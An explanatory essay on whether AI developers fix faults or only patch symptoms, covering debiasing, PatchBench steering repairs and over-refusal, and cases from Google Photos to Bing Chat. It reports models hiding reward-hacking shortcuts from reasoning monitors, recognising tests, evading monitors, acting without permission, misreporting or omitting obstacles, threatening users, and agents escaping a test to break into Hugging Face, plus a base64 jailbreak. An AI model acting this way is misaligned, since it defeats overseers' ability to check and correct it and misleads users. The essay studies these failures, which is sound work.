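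A toy example with two numbers per word shows how gender associations can remain after a repair. The first number is the word's position between "he" and "she". "Nurse" has the vector (0.5, 0.9), "receptionist" (0.4, 0.8) and "captain" (−0.5, 0.1). Setting the first number to zero makes all three words neutral between "he" and "she". But "nurse" is still close to "receptionist" and far from "captain", because the second number also differs between jobs that people associate with women and jobs they associate with men.

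Real vectors gave the same result. Gonen and Goldberg took the 1,000 words with the strongest original bias, half in each direction, and used a program to sort their corrected vectors into two groups without any information about gender. The groups matched the original bias 92.5% of the time for one correction method and 85.6% for another, where chance would give about 50%. Gonen and Goldberg also trained a classifier on 1,000 corrected words to predict the original bias of 4,000 others. It was right for 89% of words after the first method and 97% after the second.

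A classifier can recover the bias, but that doesn't prove any product would act on it. A program that only compares words with "he" and "she" would behave better after the correction. But developers also used word vectors as input to other models, and a model that sorts job applications could learn from the remaining pattern just as the classifier did. These vectors are old technology, and current language models compute a new representation of a word in each sentence. But Bias Prompts uses much the same method when it subtracts directions from the vectors for CLIP's labels.

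### Written patches, word rules and retraining

In *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches* (2022), Murty, Manning and colleagues compared several kinds of fix on the same faults. They trained T5-large, a small language model by today's standards, on sentences from film reviews to judge whether a text is positive. In restaurant reviews, the model misjudged slang such as "the tacos were the bomb". A developer can fix that with a rule that replaces "bomb" with "good", but the rule also changes sentences about police finding a real bomb in the restaurant.

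The researchers instead let a developer write a sentence of the form "If food is described as bomb, then food is good". One added part of the model, the gate, estimates the probability *g* that the condition holds for a given review. Another part works out a new answer using the consequence. The final result mixes the two:

patched answer = g × new answer + (1 − g) × old answer

Suppose the old model gives the tacos a 20% chance of being positive, the new answer is 95% and the gate is 0.9. The patched answer is then 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 87.5%. For the police report, the gate should be close to zero, so the old answer should barely change.

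The researchers tested each fix on real reviews containing slang, and then on sentences that used the same words in their ordinary sense. They also tested patches for ratings of zero to two stars on reviews that mention stars.

| Fix | Reviews with slang | Same words, ordinary sense | Reviews that mention stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.1% | 100% | 93.1% |
| Word rule | 91.9% | 88.1% | 92.7% |
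| Patch text placed in the prompt | 85.2% | 70.1% | 90.8% |
| Written patch with a gate | 93.2% | 100% | 94.5% |

A developer who looked only at slang would have called the word rule a success. The middle column shows the kind of harm that the neighbour test is meant to detect. The rule for stars made results worse even on its own subject, because it also applied to reviews that took off one star but praised everything else.

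Retraining had a similar problem. Sixteen labelled examples were enough to match the written patches on slang, but as the researchers added more, accuracy on ordinary uses of the same words fell considerably. The model had apparently learned the same word rule, that "bomb" means "good". On the star ratings, retraining needed more than 100 examples to match the patches.

The written patches also had problems. On another task, deciding whether a text describes two people as married, seven patches together raised the model's F1 score, which penalises both missed and false marriages, from 65.5 to 72.9. Six of the seven left it below 65.5 when used alone. The gate often selected patches that didn't apply, which did less damage when a better-fitting patch was available. Even with all seven, the chosen patch applied in only 72% of the cases where patching corrected the answer. In the rest, the model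 was right for the wrong reason, and those corrections may not carry over to new texts.

Murty and colleagues had to train the gate beforehand on invented examples of the kinds of patch they expected to write, and they doubted that it would handle completely new kinds. Only one patch can apply at a time, and each patch added to the library slows the system down. Current models follow written instructions far better than T5-large did, so the poor result for putting the patch in the prompt is probably out of date. The test is still relevant, and it takes little effort to write a few dozen sentences on which a fix should have no effect.

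### Variants and harmless neighbours in PatchBench

In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) turned this sort of test into a standard procedure for safety repairs. They gave eight open models 15,314 harmful requests, then used automatic filters and their own review to select each model's 50 clearest failures. In each case, the model gave usable help with a request it should have refused, so there is always something to repair.

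A language model then writes 29 neighbours for each request. Nineteen are variants that keep the harmful purpose, such as paraphrases, translations and misspellings. The other ten are harmless questions, five with the same structure as the request and five with the same alarming words. After a good repair, the model refuses the original request and its variants but still answers the harmless questions.

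The researchers tested four repairs, all of which change a model's activations while it produces a reply and leave its weights unchanged. Lu and colleagues also changed activations during replies, to keep models near their usual character. AST pushes every reply towards refusal. CAST applies the same push only when a detector finds the request harmful. AdaSteer adjusts the strength of the push to each request, and AlphaSteer learns a push that should shrink to zero on harmless requests.

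| Repair | Harmful refused, four small models | Harmless not refused, four small models | Harmful refused, Llama 4 Scout | Harmless not refused, Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.4% | 98.4% | 18.0% | 98.6% |
| AlphaSteer | 79.8% | 89.7% | 79.7% | 74.8% |
| AdaSteer | 85.3% | 83.1% | 73.6% | 84.2% |
| AST | 90.2% | 51.5% | 62.5% | 94.5% |
| CAST | 72.5% | 80.3% | 44.6% | 94.6% |

The columns for the small models, which have 3 to 8 billion parameters, show averages. On those models, AST had the highest refusal rate for harmful requests, but it also refused almost half of the harmless ones. On Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion parameters, AST was among the least likely of the four repairs to refuse requests, and AlphaSteer had the highest refusal rates for both harmful and harmless ones. A developer therefore can't rely on a ranking from small models to choose a method for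 a large one.

Even without any repair, the small models refused 30% of the harmful requests, although each group of requests started from one the model had answered. A small change of wording was often enough to produce a refusal. So when someone checks a reported failure by typing a similar request, a single refusal may come from the wording rather than a fix.

Whether a repair is worthwhile also depends on how many of the requests it affects are harmful. Suppose 10,000 requests resemble a patched failure, and 100 of them are harmful. At AdaSteer's averages for the small models, the repair would stop about 55 more harmful requests and refuse about 1,500 more harmless ones. The developer needs both numbers to decide whether that is acceptable, which it could be if the harm is a weapon but not if it is a rude joke.

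General tests of ability can miss this damage. CAST lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by only 0.07 points, but raised the share of harmless neighbours the model refused by 26 points. The reasons for refusing also varied. AlphaSteer made the same model refuse many harmless questions because they were structured like a harmful one, but alarming words alone seldom led to a refusal. A developer who tested only harmless uses of the forbidden words would have missed most of these refusals.

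The scores have some limitations. Any non-refusal to a harmless question counts as a success, even if the answer is poor. AST lowered the MMLU scores of three of the small models by 17 to 22 points, so some of the answers it allowed were probably worse than before. The software that detects refusals agreed with human judges 92.6% of the time. The researchers also tuned the repairs on separate examples of the same kinds of neighbour, which probably raised the scores above what the repairs would achieve on unfamiliar requests.

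PatchBench contains no retrained models, so it doesn't show whether cause-level repairs would do better. It gives limited evidence about transfer between models. Of its 309 distinct requests, 241 appear for only one model. But each model's list stops at 50, so another model may have failed on the same request without that failure being listed.

### A penalty on what a model wrote

Retraining a model can also treat only the symptom. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, which Google posted in October 2026, describes a training run in which this happened by accident. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Google uses automatic monitors to check that text for signs of misbehaviour, such as shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task. A program might pass the tests, for example, without solving the problem. In this run, a penalty meant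 to discourage shortcuts mistakenly acted on the written reasoning as well.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that words connected with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training. But features of its solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

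Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and, based on the 26% rise in suspicious features, 126 at the end. Unmentioned shortcuts would have grown from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The 61% drop in telltale words is therefore much larger than the drop in mentioned shortcuts. Perhaps the model wrote less about each one or used milder words. A monitor that counted telltale words would have shown a large improvement while unmentioned shortcuts quadrupled.

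In a similar run that Google used for comparison, the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. The quoted passage doesn't count the shortcuts taken in the comparison run, so it doesn't show whether the penalty also caused the extra shortcuts. Google describes the affected run as small and not part of any production model, so the effect in a full-sized run could be weaker or stronger.

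This fix would look like a repair if judged only by the removal test, because the penalty had changed the weights and there was no filter or instruction to remove. Only checking the solutions could show that the shortcuts were still there.

In a passage that thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google says its policy is to avoid training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. The commentator thinks practices of this kind have not yet applied enough pressure to seriously damage monitoring, though monitoring is getting harder for other reasons. Google does use what the monitors find to make its training tasks harder to exploit. If a task no longer rewards a shortcut, the model is less likely to learn it, and Google doesn't have to penalise the model for mentioning one.

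## What the patches show about developers' control

Google's penalty reduced how much its model wrote about shortcuts, but not how many it took. Because Google controlled the wording but not the behaviour, the question "did the developer control the model?" is too broad to answer. Control is better divided into four abilities: stopping a known output before it reaches users, predicting where a failure will appear, changing the tendency that produces it, and verifying that the tendency has changed.

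A developer can have one of these without the others. The company in the spam-filter example could get Northgate's mail delivered within minutes without suspecting that a second pharmacy had the same problem. OpenAI removed the reward signal behind the goblins but published nothing to show whether they went away.

### Scoring the three cases

| Ability | Google Photos | DALL-E 2 | Bing Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
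| Stop a known output | Yes | Partly; how often is unknown | Partly; hostile replies in short chats remained possible |
| Predict where the failure will appear | No in 2015, partly later | Yes for the bias, apparently not for the words on signs | No |
| Change the tendency | Unknown | Yes for the bias that OpenAI's filters had added; not attempted for the rest by July 2022 | Partly, through tagging; otherwise unknown |
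| Verify the change | Unknown | Yes for the filters' bias; nothing to verify for the rest | Unknown |

Google stopped the unwanted output most reliably, because Photos chose labels from a finite list and couldn't use a word that had been removed from it. OpenAI and Microsoft only made bad results less likely. The companies also had to know about a failure before they could stop it. OpenAI knew about the bias and warned of it before release. Google and Microsoft learned of their failures from users and journalists, about a month after launch for Photos and within days for Bing.

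Some of the scores for prediction are debatable. Google gets "partly" because its testers found a similar fault in the Nest camera before customers did. Microsoft gets "no" because, although a user in India had complained three months before the launch, nobody acted on the warning.

Most of the unknowns are in the last two rows, and they reflect what the companies published. Google had the model, the photos and the staff to measure how often the classifier still confused people with gorillas, and it may well have done so. The public record doesn't establish that the developers had almost no control beyond blocking outputs, or that they had repaired the models and added the patches as a precaution.

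### The argument that developers lacked control

An essay from December 2022, written within weeks of ChatGPT's release, argued that the leading AI companies did not know how to control their AIs. OpenAI had worked hard to stop ChatGPT from giving offensive or dangerous answers, mainly through post-training based on people's ratings of its answers. Users still got around the restrictions, for example by writing a request in base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters and digits. OpenAI had not programmed ChatGPT to drop its restrictions for such requests.

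The essay's evidence on how much such training can achieve comes from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that tried to train a story-writing model to avoid violence. Redwood had to find and penalise about 6,000 bad responses to halve the failure rate. If every further 6,000 halved it again, which the essay presents only as a guess, a thousandfold reduction would take about 60,000 in total and still leave some failures.

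Even unlimited examples would leave two more problems. First, developers want answers that are helpful, true and inoffensive, and these aims conflict. Penalising "I don't know" encourages a model to invent answers, and correcting that with another penalty can make it blunt. Second, a model able to recognise that it was in training could behave well there and differently afterwards.

The essay predicted that OpenAI would solve its immediate publicity problem and perhaps reach the standard of ordinary computer security, where only determined attackers get through. Its pessimism was about later systems for which a single failure would be a disaster.

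The three patches support this argument less than they appear to. The essay describes a company that tried hard to train a fault away and fell short. Google deleted a word, OpenAI edited prompts and Microsoft limited the number of turns in a conversation, and none of these was a failed attempt at training. They would support the essay's view if the companies had first tried retraining and given up, but nothing public shows that they did. A smaller case comes closest. Google banned Gmail from suggesting gendered pronouns after its team had tried several other approaches and found them unreliable.

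Bing Chat is a better candidate, because it threatened people despite being trained as a polite assistant. In *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, Hubinger (2023), an AI safety researcher, collected screenshots of these exchanges in the first days. He was mainly surprised by how bad the fine-tuning (another word for post-training) seemed to be. Many of the failures looked new, or worse than ChatGPT's. He also raised what he called "the scary hypothesis", that Bing might run on a larger model and that hostile, self-protective behaviour might be harder to remove from larger models. He cited some evidence for this from a paper he had co-written, though a commenter pointed out that its experiments covered only models playing an assistant character.

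If the fine-tuning was careless, Microsoft and OpenAI could have done better with methods they already had. But if the scary hypothesis is right and larger models resist fine-tuning, those methods would not have produced a better result, and later models would be worse.

Later events make carelessness the more likely explanation. Bing ran on a larger model, GPT-4, but OpenAI put GPT-4 into ChatGPT the following month, and that version never became known for threatening its users. The Wall Street Journal also reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft early in 2023 against rushing to integrate its technology without training it more. So OpenAI seems to have known how to make the chatbot behave better, but Microsoft decided when to launch it. That is still a failure of control, but a better training method would not have prevented it.

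In *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?*, Karnofsky asked whether the chatbot was an early sign of the dangers he had written about, and answered "yes and no". His best guess was that it was acting out a kind of story it had seen before. If so, its threats are weak evidence about whether a model might develop aims of its own.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI, makes a broader claim in *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*. It starts from OpenAI's 2023 statement that current training methods depend on people supervising the AI, and that people won't be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than they are. The three early cases can't test this. Anyone who saw the folder named "gorillas" knew at once that it was wrong. Supervision failed there because nobody at Google had looked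 at the right photos, and more testers could have fixed that.

The older cases may differ most from the current ones in how easily developers could verify a fix. A photo classifier gives the same scores in a laboratory as on a user's phone, so Google's engineers could trust their own measurements. A current model may recognise that it is being tested, which would make its test results less reliable. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes a system card which says that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. In *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*, Bensinger (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that "progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment", and that understanding what the models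 can do gets harder as they improve.

OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. This is weaker evidence of improvement if the model could tell that the tasks were simulated. A developer may be getting better at changing a model's tendencies but worse at confirming that they have changed.

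### The argument that safety belongs to the whole product

Many engineers would consider a blocked label or a session cap a normal safeguard, like the guard on a table saw, which makes the saw safer without changing the blade. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) develop this view most fully for AI in *AI safety is not a model property*. They argue that most safety questions can't be asked about a model alone, because the answers depend on where and how people use it.

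Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, the use of fake emails to lure people to harmful web pages. A phishing email may mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to click on a link. Nothing in the email itself is harmful, because the danger is in the linked page, which the model that wrote the email never receives. A developer could stop the model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all. They conclude that the defence has to come from email scanners and lists of dangerous links instead.

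The argument depends on missing context, so it fits DALL-E 2 quite well and the other two cases less well. The prompt "a CEO" doesn't specify whether the picture is for a recruitment poster in Lagos or a history of American business, and no amount of training would supply that. The Google Photos classifier had everything it needed. The photo showed a woman, and "gorilla" was wrong whatever the user meant to do with the picture. Bing's chatbot also had the context that mattered, since its instructions described it as a search assistant. Its insults would have been fine as dialogue for a villain if users had asked for a story, but they hadn't.

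Narayanan and Kapoor write that their essay is mainly about deliberate misuse and that its argument applies "less strongly" to bias and accidents. They also accept that a model should refuse some requests in any context, such as those for sexual images of children. A year earlier, Narayanan had called it bizarre that Bing seemed to lack the guardrails OpenAI had built, so he evidently thought some protection belonged in the chatbot.

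In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that blanket statements in either direction don't help. This seems right. OpenAI's current practice is closer to Cullen's position than to the title of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. In 2026 OpenAI called the model's alignment the "primary lever" against misbehaviour by the model, with monitoring as an added layer. Narayanan and Kapoor were discussing misbehaviour by users, so their position is compatible with OpenAI's.

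The comparison with the saw also has limits. An engineer who fits a guard knows where the blade is and what it can cut, but Google did not learn which other people or products the same confusion affected by deleting the label "gorilla". A guard also stays with its saw, whereas companies reuse models. If OpenAI's API lacked the diversity patch, as outside measurements suggest, then businesses that built on DALL-E 2 got the model without the fix. A product-level fix is therefore ordinary engineering for the product that has it, but the next company that builds on the model learns very little from it.

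Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that outsiders lead the search for ways to misuse AI, because developers have little incentive to look for problems they can't fix and would then have to admit to. This would have helped in all three cases. Developers also have little incentive to measure a fault that a patch already hides, since they might have to report that it is still there.

### Unable to repair, or unwilling

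In 2023, The New York Times described Google's block and Microsoft's cap as examples of a common industry approach, which is "to wall off technology features that malfunction rather than fixing them". This description fits Google Photos best. Microsoft lifted most of its restriction within four months and also changed the underlying software. OpenAI did not block any feature of DALL-E 2, and users could still ask for a CEO. Google later did block a feature when it stopped Gemini from generating any images of people.

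The newspaper left open why companies do this, and wrote of flaws that might be "unfixed, or unfixable". Outsiders can't tell from a symptom patch, on the day it appears, whether the developer couldn't repair the fault or thought the repair wasn't worth the money, the delay or the risk of another scandal. This is the main difficulty in drawing conclusions from such patches.

A patch that stays in place for years is some evidence that the developers couldn't repair the underlying fault, but the evidence is weak if the blocked feature is worth little to them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of developers who couldn't repair a fault would keep a patch for eight years, and that 60% of those who could repair it would also keep it because the feature matters so little to them. Someone who began by thinking it equally likely that the developers could or couldn't repair the fault should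 then put only a 60% probability on their being unable to (0.9 divided by 1.5). If the feature were valuable, and only 10% of the capable developers would leave it blocked, that probability would be 90%. Few people search their photos for gorillas, so Google's long block is closer to the first case.

Lifting a patch is stronger evidence of control, provided nothing else does the same job. Microsoft raised its limit on conversation length, but by then the model was refusing to discuss the subjects that had led to its worst replies. The higher limit therefore shows that Microsoft could make long conversations tolerable, but not that the model had lost its tendency to quarrel.

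A company's other products can also help show whether it chose a patch or had no better fix. In 2018 neither Photos nor Lens labelled gorillas, but Cloud Vision, Google's service for businesses, did. This suggests that Google had a choice, at least about where to accept the risk. The Nest camera suggests that Google had no better fix. If it had known in 2015 how to prevent the confusion, it would probably have used that knowledge in a later camera from the start. But one team may have had the knowledge and failed to pass it to another, which often happens in large companies.

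ChatGPT was much harder to provoke than Bing's chatbot, so developers could build a calmer chatbot with the methods of early 2023. Apple's photo search, like Google's, didn't return monkeys, but this is weaker evidence of what developers could control. It could mean that the two companies couldn't solve the labeling problem despite their wealth, or that Apple was being cautious after seeing what happened to Google.

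When OpenAI patched DALL-E 2, it had just used reweighting to undo the bias from its own filters, so it knew how to change the model's defaults by changing the data. It also had a million people waiting for the beta, which suggests that it chose not to delay the release. But time pressure may not fully explain the decision. OpenAI had far more money and better methods by 2025, and GPT-4o still drew men in 79% of its pictures of one person. Either the defaults were harder to change than the reweighting had made them look, or OpenAI never gave them much priority.

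"Unable" and "unwilling" also overlap, because whether Google could repair the fault depends on what counts as a repair. Google could probably meet the usual standard of image recognition, but it could not meet the standard of Mitchell, who defended the block because even one mistake could do great damage.

The best evidence would come from inside the companies: error rates with the patch switched off, the date of each measurement, and what staff thought a repair would require. Without it, the public record supports only rough judgements. Bing's failures seem to have come mostly from a choice to launch early. DALL-E 2's seem to have come from a choice about timing and a problem that was harder than OpenAI's announcement suggested. The public record isn't enough to settle the Google Photos case.

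A developer can also decline to release a product, which reveals more about the developer's control than a patch does. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, describes internal tests in which the model sometimes continued projects without asking permission and did not accurately report what it had and had not done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become less "lazy" about difficult tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

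A patch might have hidden this trade-off. By withholding the model, OpenAI in effect admitted that it could not yet make it both as persistent and as restrained as it wanted. By contrast, OpenAI widened access to DALL-E 2 two days after announcing its patch in 2022, and Microsoft kept Bing's chatbot running throughout in 2023.

### Whether these were alignment failures

People often cite all three cases as early examples of misaligned AI, but whether they are depends on the definition of alignment. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defines it as AI systems being "aligned with what the people building them are seeking to achieve". Hubinger used a similar criterion when commenters asked how he had chosen his Bing examples, saying that the model was misaligned relative to what Microsoft and OpenAI had presumably wanted.

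By that definition, all three systems had alignment failures. Google didn't want to insult its users, OpenAI said it wanted more varied pictures, and Microsoft didn't want its search engine to threaten journalists. But the definition covers every unwanted output, including a wrong label from a classifier that mistakes a cat for a dog and a wrong answer from a calculator with a faulty key. It therefore doesn't distinguish alignment failures from other faults.

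A narrower definition, common among people who study the subject, counts only cases in which a system can do what its developers want but does something else. One way to apply it is to ask whether a more capable model, trained the same way on the same kind of data, would fail less often.

The label "gorilla" was mainly a failure of capability, since a better image classifier would make fewer mistakes of every kind, including this one. But standard training doesn't account for how much a mistake hurts people. Alignment researchers worry about this kind of gap between what training rewards and what the developer wants, although here it only made a rare error more harmful.

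A better image generator would not help in the same way. DALL-E 2 could already draw a woman running a company when asked. It drew men by default because OpenAI trained it to match its data, and a more capable model would match the same data more closely. The skewed default is therefore an alignment failure in the narrow sense, though an odd one, since OpenAI chose the data and the model matched it as trained. It is also hard to say what the default should have been, because OpenAI's target, the world's population, was only one of several reasonable ones.

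Bing's chatbot fits the narrow definition best. It could be polite and useful, as its advice about the rake showed, but two replies later it went back to declaring its love. Some of Hubinger's commenters objected to the word "misaligned". They argued that a language model can write "I am thinking of ways to harm you" without containing anything like a plan to harm someone, just as an actor can play a murderer without intending to kill anyone. Others replied that the difference matters less once software carries out the steps a model writes, because a role-played plan then has the same effects as a sincere one.

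In 2023 this was mostly a thought experiment because Bing's chatbot could only write and search the web, but it no longer is. Bensinger reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks with little human involvement) got out of a secure test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide what they had done.

The Gradient objects to Bostrom's definition because "the people building them" are a few private companies, whose aims may differ from everyone else's. For example, once Google had deleted the label, the product did what Google wanted and was aligned by Bostrom's definition, but Alciné, whose friend the classifier had mislabelled, still had no reason to trust it. The definition also doesn't specify whether it applies to the model or to the whole product, and a symptom patch can make the product conform while leaving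 the model unchanged.

### What openness adds

OpenAI's July 2022 announcement did not say that it was adding words to prompts, which readers had to work out from pictures of signs. Four years later, OpenAI described a similar fix much more plainly. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) acknowledges that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. It adds that instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, substantially reduce these omissions.

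An omission like this can be harmful. Suppose someone asks Codex to check a year of sales records, and the file for March is missing. Codex should mention the missing file in its report. If it only gives a total for the year, the user finds out months later, or never.

The added instructions are a symptom patch, since they do not change the model's weights and the omissions should return if the instructions are removed. Because OpenAI named the failure, the product and the type of fix, a reader can conclude that the tendency is in the model. A company that builds its own coding tool on GPT-6.2 without similar instructions should therefore expect the higher rate of omissions and can test for it. The 2022 announcement did not allow these conclusions, so businesses that built on DALL-E 2 had no such warning.

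Of the four abilities, openness mostly improves prediction and verification. OpenAI found the problem in its own tests and told people where to expect it. It also measured a reduction, though that result may be unreliable if the model recognised the test. thezvi expects such evaluations to become more misleading over time, and therefore treats even an unchanged score as a sign that the situation has worsened. Openness does not help developers change the tendency itself, because publishing an instruction doesn't make it any less shallow.

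OpenAI clearly knew about the omissions when it released the models, so it must have judged them acceptable with the patch in place. This narrows the question of whether it was unable to remove them or chose not to. Seven weeks earlier, it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model reported its own actions inaccurately. That is a related fault, and OpenAI presumably thought it worse to misreport an action than to leave out an obstacle. It is still unknown whether OpenAI could have trained the omissions away with a few more months.

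Outsiders also cannot tell from one disclosed patch how many undisclosed ones a product contains. Companies choose which failures to report and may pick the mild ones. They can also have good reasons for silence, since a detailed account of a filter against weapons requests would help people get past it. That reason hardly applied to DALL-E 2, where the undisclosed detail was the addition of the word "female" to some prompts.

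Openness is useful to developers who build on a model because it lets them know what the model does without added instructions. OpenAI publishes guides for them with sample prompts. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that in the latest guide, OpenAI advises developers to reconsider old instructions such as "be concise". GPT-6 Astra tended towards long, heavily formatted answers, and many developers probably added such a line to counter this. GPT-6.2 Astra is briefer by default, so the same line could now make its answers too short.
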